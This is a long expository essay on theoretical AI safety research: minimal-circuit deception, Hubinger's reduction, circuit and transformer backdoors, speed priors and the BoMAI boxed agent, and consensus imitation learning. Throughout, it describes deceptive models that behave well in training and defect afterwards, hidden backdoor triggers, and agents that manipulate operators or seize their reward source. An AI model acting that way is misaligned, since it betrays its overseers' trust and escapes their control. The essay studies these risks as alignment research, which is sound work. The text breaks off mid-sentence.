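A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, each gate computing a simple function of its input bits, such as AND or OR. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate takes one unit of time and starts as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is the running time and size is the total work.

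A circuit's size, the number of gates it contains, can differ greatly from its depth, the length of its longest chain of gates. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Done one after another, they form a chain 1,023 additions long, but adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on takes only 10 rounds. A table holding the answers to every possible 20-bit question needs only about 20 layers of selectors to find the right entry, but on the order of a million gates. A search for the shallowest circuit would therefore favor enormous tables, whereas Christiano's question concerns the circuit with the fewest gates.

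Gate count also differs from program length because a circuit has no loops. It needs a separate set of gates each time it applies a law of nature, like the networks without weight sharing that Christiano had already guessed were benign. In the earlier example, the simulator hypothesis was 200 bits shorter than the direct one. Building a fixed bit into a circuit takes at most about one gate, so this advantage saves a few hundred gates at most. Those gates could perform only a few hundred elementary operations, and simulating a civilization takes vastly more.

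### Why a deceiver should have gates to spare

Suppose a circuit reasons about whether to predict well, and during training always concludes that it should. Christiano's intuition is that a designer could replace this reasoning with its conclusion. The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well.

The intuition is easy to prove in one case. Suppose a single wire in the circuit carries a 1 when the circuit is going to answer honestly and a 0 when it isn't. If we replace the wire with a constant 1, we can delete the gate that produced it and any gates that fed only into that gate. If the new circuit performs at least as well on the training inputs, the original was not minimal. For example, if 50,000 of a predictor's million gates compute whether it is still being tested, removing them leaves 950,000.

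The same step removes a fixed trigger, such as a 128-bit password that never occurs in training, because the wire that signals "password present" always carries a 0. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that a deceptive model could defect at random with some probability instead of detecting the end of training. The step also works on this model. Fixing the wire that controls the choice, so that the model never defects, removes its errors in training, and the smaller circuit therefore performs better as well.

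The proof fails if there is no such wire. An agent might use the same gates to work out both the right answer and what serves its goals. Christiano noted that the parts of a computation can be tangled in extremely complex ways. In the extreme case, someone could obfuscate the daemon cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller circuit that does the same job. He concluded that most of the obvious proof strategies would fail.

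Commenters replied that the proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, however hard it is to find. Deliberate obfuscation may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because one known method roughly doubles the length of a circuit and adds further overhead. Its output is therefore never the smallest circuit for the job. But a minimal circuit could still be tangled without deliberate obfuscation, because using one gate for two purposes saves a gate.

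Christiano considered definitions the most serious difficulty, because nobody had precisely defined "daemon", "optimization" or the kind of "generic" problem the claim should cover. He expected attempts at a proof to produce better definitions.

### Agents that come with the problem

Early replies showed why the word "generic" was needed. One commenter imagined the smallest circuit that runs any program it receives for a fixed number of steps. If it receives a program for an intelligent agent, the circuit runs that agent because the task requires it.

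One proposal was a series of games in which a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, so during training it imitates another agent, chosen to draw the learner into a strategy with a strong counter. The smallest accurate circuit reproduces that agent, so the learner wins in training but loses in the later games.

Wei Dai gave an example from evolution. Suppose the task is to leave as many descendants as humans do in some range of environments. Working out every action from that goal takes a lot of computation, so the smallest circuit would probably pursue useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food and making allies. In a different environment it would keep pursuing them, even if they no longer led to descendants.

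Christiano accepted the point and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon pursues something that happens to produce good performance in training, as in Wei Dai's example. A "downstream" daemon performs well because it has worked out that this helps it survive. Christiano thought upstream daemons were more likely but easier to deal with, because testing in a wider range of situations would expose them. He said his argument about minimal circuits could plausibly apply only to downstream daemons. These are also the kind that matters for universal induction, since simulators predict well in order to keep their influence.

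### Hubinger's reduction

In September 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, published *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* He argued that the smallest circuit for some tasks would be deceptive if two assumptions hold. He modeled a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its score is its expected total reward.

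1. *Assumed.* There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it.
2. *Assumed.* On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. *Constructed.* Merge the tasks into a single decision process that contains all their states. Every state keeps its own actions and rewards, and no action leads from one task into another. Each run begins by drawing a task at random and then a starting state from that task.
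4. *Proved.* A circuit's expected score on the merged process equals its average score on the separate tasks. If it scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on three tasks, it scores 0.90 on the merged process. The same circuits therefore reach the target in both settings, and the smallest of them is the same circuit.
5. *Proved.* The merged process includes the task from step 2, on which this circuit runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the merged process therefore behaves deceptively on some inputs.

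Hubinger supported the first assumption with tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data." People solve such tasks with machine learning, so the most efficient circuit for a large collection of them might use it too.

Hubinger supported the second assumption by arguing that simplicity favors deception. The simplest program that solves a complex task may well be a powerful optimizer with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not the ones its designers intended. Such an optimizer could gain by performing well until it has a chance to defect. If real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, as he suggested, then a fast learning procedure has to favor simple policies to some extent, so the smallest circuit has the same risk of deception. He cautioned that the argument about the simplest program does not straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning systems.

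The reduction avoids the spare-gates argument because the search finds the deceptive policy while the circuit is running and stores it as data, not in the wiring. The circuit needs enough gates to run the policy for the hardest task, so a policy for an easier task could use the leftover capacity to check whether it is still in training, without adding any gates. Fixing a wire at a constant value to disable the check would also damage the circuit's performance on other tasks, which use the same gates.

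Hubinger explained that the fastest way to search need not produce the fastest policy. The pressure for efficiency acts on the circuit as a whole, and nothing makes the inner search look for minimal circuits too. He called this problem "forwarding the guarantee", and several researchers have since tried to pass a preference for speed on to learned models.

### Storing policies instead of learning them

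The first assumption drew the most criticism. One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have the finished policy built in. People use machine learning on images because they can't write the solution down, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know how to write. By Christiano's own reasoning, it should contain no unnecessary computation, such as a search for a policy it could have stored.

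Hubinger had anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. A circuit that stores a policy for each task needs more gates with every additional task, while a learner stays about the same size, so with enough tasks the learner must be smaller. If, to use invented figures, each stored policy takes 2,000 gates and a general learner takes 10 million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 5,000 tasks.

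The commenter also described an intermediate design, in which a circuit solves problems with general heuristics and no search. Suppose this takes 3 million gates, plus 300 more for each task.

| Number of tasks | Stored policies | Shared heuristics | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 million gates | 3.3 million | 10 million |
| 5,000 | 10 million | 4.5 million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 6 million | 10 million |
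| 50,000 | 100 million | 18 million | 10 million |

With the heuristics available, the learner is the smallest circuit only when there are more than about 23,000 tasks. No one knows the real figures, and these only illustrate the comparison.

The size of a table of stored answers also depends on the environment. If nothing in a task is random, the table only has to list the best sequence of moves. If 20 coin tosses affect the task, a complete table has to cover about a million possible sequences, so it becomes large much sooner. Hubinger added that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, which strongly disfavors giant tables. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that he doubted anything could do much better than gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill.

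The commenter agreed that a table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the best solution to consist of very good heuristics. In his view, one learns when one doesn't know enough about a problem to write the heuristics down.

A circuit that searches also needs gates for every candidate policy it tests. Testing all 30-bit policies at 1,000 gates each would take about 10^12 gates. Storing the winning policy for one task might take only about 30 gates, so blind search would make the circuit smaller only if there were tens of billions of tasks. The first assumption therefore requires an efficient search method, such as gradient descent.

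Learning from examples also does not have to involve a search over policies. A circuit could classify a new image by finding the most similar training image and copying its label. It would learn from the data in its input without creating a new agent that could deceive anyone. Hubinger's argument requires tasks on which simple methods like this are too inaccurate or too large, and he did not show that such tasks exist. In a later discussion of whether ordinary training produces models that search, a critic argued that search is not computationally optimal for current tasks and architectures. This does not necessarily refute Hubinger's argument, because the critic was describing the typical case and Hubinger needed only one suitable set of tasks in principle.

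### A proof that never mentions deception

Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception. Every step would still hold if "deceptive" were replaced with "outputs a prime number on some input". The proof also doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches. It requires only that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks be deceptive on at least one of them.

The converse is trivial, because if the smallest circuit for a single task is deceptive, then the set containing only that task has the property. The commenter therefore read the result as showing that two open problems are equivalent, one about sets of tasks and one about single tasks.

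On this reading, merging the tasks provides no new evidence that minimal circuits can be deceptive, and the argument depends entirely on the two assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general, but replied that the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be much less confident of similar assumptions about other properties. He concluded that penalizing computation could not fully solve deception but might still be part of a solution.

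### Christiano's second question

In June 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question. He accepted that a minimal circuit may do some learning internally and so produce a deceptive optimizer.

He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for minimal circuits can itself cause deceptive behavior, or whether something else is always responsible. If something else is always responsible, penalizing computation could still be useful, because designers might get a learned model to apply the same penalty in its own searches. Christiano thought it was totally unclear whether this would work, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage people.

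In all the proposed examples, the deception has a source other than the outer search for the smallest circuit. In the program-running example and the game, the agent is part of the task. In Hubinger's reduction, it comes from an inner search that does not look for minimal circuits. To show that the outer search produces deception, an example would need a task with no agents in its data and no need for learning, whose smallest solution still predicted well for strategic reasons. The argument about fixing a wire rules out such an example only when the strategic reasoning can be separated from the rest of the computation.

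### One gate above the minimum

The spare-gates argument applies to the exact minimum, which is very hard to find. There are more than 10^300 ways to wire 100 two-input gates on ten inputs, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that finding the smallest circuit for a given function is intractable in general. A practical method would produce a circuit somewhat larger than the minimum.

In a paper on verifying circuits, *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show how much a single extra gate can change. They study threshold circuits, in which a gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. They take any function that such a circuit can compute with s gates and choose t of its input bits as a possible trigger. For each of the 2^t patterns those bits can form, they build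 a separate circuit by adding one gate that recognizes the pattern and overrides the output.

This produces 2^t look-alikes with s + 1 gates each. Every look-alike is correct on all inputs without its trigger and wrong on at least one input with it. No input contains two of the triggers, so a test example can rule out at most one look-alike. With a 100-bit trigger there are about 10^30 of them, and ruling them all out takes at least that many examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove that, for some functions, a number of examples polynomial in the input length is enough to rule out every rival with at most s gates, but ruling out every rival with at most s + 1 gates takes exponentially many.

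In a Boolean circuit whose gates have two inputs each, recognizing a trigger takes a number of gates proportional to the trigger's length. A 100-bit trigger needs about 100 gates, or 0.01% of a million-gate circuit. A method that finds a circuit within 0.01% of the minimum size could therefore still return one that checks for the trigger.

The theorem shows that testing can't exclude the look-alikes once the size limit is slightly loose. It doesn't show that a learning procedure would choose one, and the look-alikes are not agents. The same paper proves a similar result for a type of Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one extra attention head and six extra coordinates in its internal state. In an experiment on recognizing correct binary additions, some Transformers made no errors in extensive checks but failed on a larger test set, often on different inputs from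 one another.

### Backdoors in circuits

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger and leaves its ordinary behavior almost intact. A deceptive model is similar, with signs that training has ended as the trigger. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used this analogy in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which defines a game between an attacker and a defender:

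1. The attacker chooses an original function with yes-or-no outputs, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The rules draw a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

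A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. For the defender to win against a network with a million parameters, the two functions would have to disagree on far fewer than one input in a million.

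The winning strategy is to train several new models on samples of the given function's behavior and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function on the input in question, the defender declares a backdoor. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center doubts that this would work against deception, because a deceptive model's trigger comes from its own careful reasoning rather than a random draw, and training new models might produce deception again.

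If the defender has only polynomial time, then under certain cryptographic assumptions the attacker can hide a backdoor in a polynomial-size circuit so well that the defender does almost no better than guessing. The backdoored function differs from the original on only one input. The attacker builds it from a pseudorandom function that they can alter at a single point, and uses an obfuscator to hide the alteration.

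This theorem formalizes Christiano's 2018 worry about obfuscation, but it doesn't settle his question about the smallest circuit, because "polynomial size" allows circuits far larger than the minimum and the obfuscation itself makes the circuit larger. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but points out that most trained networks are already largely opaque. A defender who could observe the whole training process would also have information that the defender in the game lacks.

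*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyzes another version of the problem, in which someone has to decide whether a given network contains a trigger, a small patch of fixed values that forces the network to give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the input contains. Even checking one proposed patch requires determining whether it works on every possible input. The analysis is about inspecting a finished network, so it would apply to a minimal circuit only after someone had found it.

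No published theorem appears to settle either of Christiano's questions. The answer to the original question is no if Hubinger's two assumptions hold, but nobody has produced a set of tasks that satisfies them. The narrower question has no accepted counterexample and no proof, partly because there is still no agreed formal definition of a deceptive circuit. It is also unclear how far an answer would apply to trained models. The 2022 review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that it isn't clear how directly ideas about speed priors carry over from circuits and Turing machines to neural networks.

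## Priors that charge each world-model for its computation, 2019–2021

A penalty of 2^t on running time stops a predictor from learning, because the penalty on the true hypothesis grows with every observation. One way to avoid this is to divide time into episodes and penalize each hypothesis once, according to how much computation it may use per episode. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence") around such a penalty. They were addressing a danger other than simulators, but discussion of their work soon extended to simulators.

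### The agent in the box

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses actions to maximize a reward. Cohen and his coauthors worried that a sufficiently capable learner would do best by seizing control of whatever supplies its reward, and of any people who might interfere. They designed BoMAI's setup to remove this incentive. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and if the operator opens the door early, the remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI considers only the current episode's reward, and its actions can't affect anything outside the room until that reward is final.

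BoMAI uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each world-model in a large class. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model and plans with it.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. The probability of this is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching, up to a maximum of 1. Because the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over all episodes. The probability could therefore fall as 1/i in episode i, but not as slowly as 1/√i. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to any chosen accuracy. Both results assume realizability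 for the environment and the mentor's behavior.

### Two models that fit the same data

BoMAI has to learn that the outside world is irrelevant to its reward, but its data may not show this. For example, one world-model, the operator model, simulates the world until the operator types a reward, and outputs that reward. Another, the memory model, simulates the world for another year, and then outputs whatever value the computer's memory holds for that reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models make identical predictions.

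The two models lead to very different plans. Under the memory model, the best plan might be to trick the operator into creating something outside that gains power and edits the memory within the year. Cohen and his coauthors call a world-model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by actions in the episode. The memory model is not benign, but it isn't a malign hypothesis either, because it doesn't need scheming inhabitants. The choice between the two models depends entirely on the prior.

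### From steps to memory cells

The prior went through three versions. In each, a world-model's weight includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is a limit on some resource the model may use during an episode. Raising ℓ by one unit adds log₂(1/β) bits to the model's penalty, so a smaller β means a stronger penalty.

| Version | What ℓ limits | Other factor in the weight | Amnesia drug |
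|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, early 2019 | Steps per episode | About 2^(−K), for the machine's description | Yes |
| Paper, May 2019 | Steps per episode | S^(−2−ε) · (c₁S)^(−c₂S), for a machine with S states | Yes |
| Conference paper, 2020 | Memory cells during an episode | Left open, if the entropy is finite | No |

Christiano found the flaw in the forum version. If simulating the true physics takes 10^15 steps per episode and β is 0.999, the penalty is about 1.4 × 10^12 bits. A rival machine could hold a table of correct predictions for the first N episodes and look up each answer almost instantly. The table would be astronomically large, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low, because a short program can compute it from the laws of physics, and this prior did not count that program's running time. The table adds little more to the machine's description than the bits needed to specify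 N. Short programs can specify enormous numbers, so the true physics would not outweigh such rivals until N was too large for any program of about 10^12 bits to specify. Cohen conceded the point.

The May 2019 version counts the machine's states instead. It divides a total weight of S^(−2−ε) equally among the (c₁S)^(c₂S) machines with S states, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the design of the machine. To use a table, a machine needs either enough states to store it or enough steps to compute it, and the prior penalizes steps beyond a fixed initial allowance.

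Counting steps had another drawback. The memory model simulates a year ahead, but BoMAI will still be running during that year, so the model can reuse the simulation unless it predicted BoMAI's later actions wrongly. To force wrong predictions, the designers ended each episode with a random draw that decided whether the operator had to take an amnesia-causing drug before leaving. The memory model would then often have to discard a simulated year and start again. A commenter objected that simulating the wrong branch might still be useful, for instance for understanding the operator's mind. Cohen replied that the argument needed only some of the work to be useless, but he could not derive that premise from a simpler assumption.

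The conference paper penalized memory instead of computation steps. During an episode, its machine can write predictions but can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. A model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it afterward without penalty. A model in which this episode's reward depends on outside events must compute those events during the episode, within its ℓ cells. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, confirm that their safety result requires a penalty on memory rather than time.

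### Why an endless environment keeps its weight

A speed prior that divides each hypothesis's weight by its total running time gives an endless process no weight in the limit. The 2016 theorems showed that a predictor that averages over all hypotheses can still have good loss bounds. But BoMAI plans with a single model, and Cohen could not see how to get a guarantee for a model whose weight falls to zero.

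Limiting computation per episode keeps the penalty from growing over time. If the true environment takes 10^15 steps per episode, it takes 10^21 steps over a million episodes, and dividing by total time would keep lowering its weight. The factor β^ℓ may be extremely small, but it doesn't change with the number of episodes, so the true model can eventually overtake every less accurate rival as evidence accumulates.

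The memory version works similarly. Between episodes, the machine stores the history of the outside world on the unlimited tape, so that history can grow forever. The room can be in only finitely many configurations, so a fixed number of cells is enough to model what happens inside it.

### The assumption and the theorem

The safety result depends on the paper's Space Requirements Assumption, which states that any world-model that is sufficiently accurate but not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. "Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition because it limits the total difference between the model's predictions and the truth over the entire future. The intuition is that an accurate model has to track the room, and tracking the outside world as well takes extra memory.

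As evidence, Cohen and his coauthors looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Among agents that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the intuition, but the assumption has to hold for every possible world-model, including very strange ones, and working programs provide little evidence about those.

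Given the assumption, the theorem states that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward BoMAI plans only with benign models. The proof has four steps:

1. Combine all the models that use more memory than the true one into a single weighted mixture.
2. An earlier result of Hutter's shows that the mixture can keep returning to a lead of c to 1 over the true model, in the probability each gave to the data, with a chance of at most 1/c.
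3. Choose β so small that the true model's prior odds against the mixture exceed c to 1. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/c, BoMAI then eventually stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one.
4. The model BoMAI chooses also becomes accurate. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one is benign.

### How small is small enough

The theorem does not give a value for β, but its proof allows a rough estimate. Suppose a model's weight is β^ℓ times a factor w for its machine. The prior odds in step 3 are then at least w(1 − β)/β, so β must be less than about w/c. If the true machine takes 700 bits to describe, like the direct hypothesis in the first section, and the acceptable chance of failure is one in a thousand, β must be about 2^(−710).

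At that value of β, each memory cell a model uses lowers its log prior probability by 710 bits. If an accurate model of the room needs a million cells, BoMAI would have to collect about 710 million bits of evidence before it gave that model more weight than one that used almost no memory. A larger β might be safe, since the proof gives a sufficient value and not the exact threshold. But the sufficient value depends on the true model, which the designer doesn't know.

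The theorem also doesn't limit how many episodes pass before BoMAI becomes benign, or what happens in the meantime. Christiano pointed out that any bad incentive that shows up in wrong predictions can cause trouble only finitely many times, because the responsible model loses probability each time. He thought the limiting result would have held even without the amnesia drug. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that did not depend on the agent trying dangerous things first.

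Wei Dai raised a related concern about the version that counted steps. However small β is, BoMAI keeps moving to slower and more accurate models as evidence accumulates, so a small β seems only to postpone the danger. Cohen replied that β is meant to decide between equally accurate models, where a slower model could otherwise win by being shorter. He suggested starting with a very small β and raising it, because a model allowed almost no computation just outputs coin tosses, which are useless but safe. Dai objected that a designer who doesn't know how wide the range of safe and useful values is, or whether there is one, could raise β too far.

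### Could simulators use a better speed prior than ours?

Cohen had offered cash prizes for criticism of the forum post, and the largest, $120, went to Dai. Dai argued that if simulating quantum physics exactly takes exponential time, the most probable world-model might instead contain aliens who have found fast ways of predicting the operator. At some point, these aliens could make BoMAI print something that manipulates the operator's mind.

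Cohen compared two programs. Program A runs the aliens' prediction method directly. Program B simulates aliens who choose that method, use it for a while and then turn on the user. B has to do everything A does and more, so it is slower and should lose to A. Dai answered that B could be much shorter, because a good method for predicting humans might take many bits to write down, while a world whose aliens would invent it might take few. He added that B's extra running time hardly matters if β is close enough to 1 for exact physics to win in a reasonable time.

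Cohen then argued that the aliens' method should have a short description. The aliens don't know which world they are predicting, so they would draw predictions from something like a speed prior. Their prior would improve on ours by taking into account that someone in the target world is using such a prior. But a direct program could contain this improved prior without any aliens, and would be shorter than one that also specified a world in which life evolves and chooses that prior. Dai replied that the aliens would also favor worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over. Cohen accepted that a direct program with all these adjustments might be longer than the aliens' program, because only someone planning an attack would naturally make the extra adjustments.

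Christiano joined the discussion of whether the aliens are limited to short methods. Cohen held that anyone choosing from an infinite list has to favor the items near the beginning, so the aliens could do no better than use another ordering of the same list. Christiano thought their ordering would be far better than ours. Fast methods for predicting our physics are long because they contain many approximations. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast approximation takes N bits, with N much larger than n. Finding the approximation directly with a speed prior takes N bits. The aliens need only about n bits, because they can discover the laws and then work out the approximation by reasoning.

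Cohen called this comparison unfair because the aliens had seen evidence and the speed prior had not. In his view, good reasoning is just Bayesian updating, which BoMAI does too. Christiano disagreed, arguing that someone who knows the laws can judge an approximation by how closely it matches them, without first seeing how well it predicts the data. He conceded that the speed prior also contains a short program that does science and then approximates, but he thought this program was the part that might have goals of its own.

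Cohen's final argument was that "do science" is shorter than "do science, then betray the user". He proposed a plain search procedure that takes a slow model and finds a fast approximation to it. Christiano replied that an exhaustive search would be far too slow to have any weight under the prior, and asked for a search method for which every goal-directed alternative would be either slower or longer. Cohen had no specific algorithm, but noted that the most useful algorithms people have found tend to be short. Christiano saw good arguments for safety only in the extreme case where running time is all that counts, which would rule out reasoning altogether. He later added that part of the disagreement arose because he had misread how the prior treated the computation needed to construct a model.

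### Machines that can't run arbitrary code at full speed

The other disagreement was about how much slower simulated aliens would be. A prior that divides by t penalizes a hypothesis by only one bit for running twice as long. Under β^ℓ with β = 0.999, if a direct predictor takes 10^15 steps, the penalty for running 1% longer is about 14 billion bits. If β is so close to 1 that the penalty for all 10^15 steps is 1.4 bits, doubling the steps adds only another 1.4 bits. Whether a small slowdown would defeat the simulators therefore depends on β.

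Cohen thought that the aliens would always be slower because they would have to run their prediction method on a computer inside a simulated world. He was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time. Dai suggested that the winning model might instead be an artificial intelligence written directly into the program, with no evolved life. Like Taylor's zoo hypothesis, this would avoid the computation needed to simulate a civilization. Cohen answered that any system general enough to carry out many methods is slower at each one than a machine built for it.

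Christiano disagreed. Every program in the prior runs on some universal machine, so a program could let the aliens write new code for that machine and then hand control to that code. He suggested that a single programming error in the simulated physics would be enough to allow this. The aliens' method would then run directly on the machine, without being slowed by the simulation.

Dai pointed out that this works only on some machines. C, for example, has no instruction that takes a string and runs it as fast as compiled C code. Christiano agreed, but thought a speed prior should use a machine that can run arbitrary programs without much slowdown, for the same reasons that people want a universal machine. He was willing to give up this property if that made the prior safer. Cohen explained that BoMAI's prior lacks it because each world-model is a separate Turing machine with its own fixed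 rules and does not run on a shared universal machine.

A reasoner in such a machine would have to interpret any new method step by step. Dai answered that the fastest parts could be built into the machine's own rules. The prior would find such machines without anyone designing them. Cohen saw a trade-off, because every built-in part makes the description longer, and once everything is built in, the result is the prediction method with a betrayal added. Christiano countered that building in the innermost part of one loop, where a program spends nearly all its time, would recover almost all the lost speed. Cohen asked for an example of such a loop, and the thread ends without one.

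The later switch from penalizing steps to penalizing memory makes much of this dispute irrelevant to BoMAI, but it doesn't help against simulators. That version doesn't penalize computation between episodes, so simulated aliens could do all their research then and carry a compact set of predictions into the next episode. The theorem still implies that they can't mislead BoMAI forever, but it allows them some successful attacks first.

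### Kosoy's convolved prior

In 2021, in a discussion with Christiano about predictors that defer to a human, Kosoy proposed a prior that treats the two parts of a hypothesis differently. She wanted to remove the advantage that simulators get from a short output channel. The laws of physics seem to be short but may take enormous computation. A bridge rule seems to be the opposite, easy to compute but possibly long to describe. Her prior therefore favors brevity in the laws and ease of computation in the bridge rule. To draw a hypothesis from it:

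1. Draw a program h from the universal prior. This stands for the laws of physics.
2. Draw a whole number n with a probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is a very small positive number.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random, with every possible set of rules equally likely. A finite automaton reads a string once, symbol by symbol, and moves from state to state according to a fixed table.
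4. Run the automaton on the output of h. The result is the predicted data.

The distribution in step 2 makes very large automata common. When α is 0.01, n exceeds a trillion about 76% of the time. Kosoy's idea is that every hypothesis then has a large budget for its bridge rule, so a simulator gains nothing by needing a smaller one. She expected, but did not prove, that two agents in the same universe with this prior and roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs as α goes to zero.

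Mathematically, her prior is still a simplicity prior, and it differs from the universal prior by at most a constant factor. She noted that the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor. In the example from the first section, removing both the 300-bit bridge rule and the 150-bit channel would cut the simulator's lead from 200 bits to 50, and the remaining 50 would come from the simpler laws of its world.

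Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant universes. A very short program can run every possible program, so if the prior doesn't penalize the bridge rule's complexity, the rule can pick out any one of them, and no law of nature is penalized for its complexity. Kosoy replied that her version does penalize the bridge rule's complexity. Picking out a program of k bits takes an automaton with roughly k particular states. The chance that a random automaton with m states contains those k states is about m^(−k), which is much less than the 2^(−k) chance of drawing the program directly from the universal prior. For a 100-bit program and a trillion states, the chances are about 10^(−1200) and 10^(−30), respectively.

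This estimate seems to count against the direct hypothesis as well, because its bridge rule also needs a particular automaton. If that automaton has more essential states than the simulators' channel, the same formula makes it less likely. Kosoy does not explain in the outline how the large budget would overcome this.

Christiano had broader reservations. He saw the proposal as an attempt to write down the correct universal prior, and the usual prior has flaws besides its treatment of bridge rules. It doesn't account for the existence of observers, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He feared that attackers would exploit any error that remained. Kosoy thought that most errors would be harmless. If a prior is biased toward a certain kind of universe, the simulators it favors will mostly have evolved in universes of that kind. They will tend to share the bias and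 target similar universes, which makes them less of a threat to a world like ours.

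## Deferring when plausible hypotheses disagree: consensus imitation, 2021

A KWIK learner defers whenever any surviving hypothesis disagrees, however improbable that hypothesis is. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) let only the more probable hypotheses trigger deferral, and they allowed for stochastic behavior. Their consensus learner acts only to the extent that all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise defers. Cohen announced it in a February 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and presented it as protection against hypotheses with goals of their own, including simulators.

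The learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator. At each step it either picks an action from a finite list or asks the demonstrator to pick one. Each hypothesis is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action given everything that has happened so far. The hypotheses need to describe only the demonstrator, not the world containing the learner's computer. Cohen noted that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which in theory makes realizability easier to satisfy than for a predictor of the whole universe.

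### The plausible set

The learner starts with a prior weight for each policy and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. A number α between 0 and 1 controls its caution. Each step goes as follows:

1. Rank the policies by their current weight. A policy is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
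2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. Take the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose, and carry out the choice.

If a(1), a(2) and so on are the possible actions, the probability of a query is

θ = 1 − Σ (lowest probability that any plausible policy gives a(i)).

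The plausible set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth-ranked policy can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. When all plausible policies give the same probabilities, θ is zero and the learner acts alone.

### One step with three policies

Suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who approves or refuses payments, and that α is 0.05. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Weight before | Approve | Refuse | Weight after the clerk approves |
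|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.037 |

All three policies are plausible at first. The lowest probability that any of them assigns to approving is 0.3, from C, and the lowest for refusing is 0.1, from A. The learner therefore approves with probability 0.3, refuses with probability 0.1, and asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.6.

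If the learner asks and the clerk approves, C's weight falls to 3.7% of the total, below the 5% threshold, so C drops out. The lowest probabilities are now 0.8 and 0.1, and the query probability falls from 60% to 10%. C returns if the clerk refuses the next payment the learner asks about, because its weight then rises to about 17%.

If A is the clerk's true policy, the clerk refuses 10% of payments. Before C dropped out, 16% of the payments the learner handled would have been refused, 10% by the learner itself and 6% by the clerk when the learner asked. Afterward the figure is 11%. In general, while the true policy is in the plausible set, the learner's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, and asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. So no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and an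 action the demonstrator would never take has a probability of zero.

### How often the learner asks

Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The only assumption behind the query theorem is realizability, and the learner's list of policies may be infinite. The theorem states that

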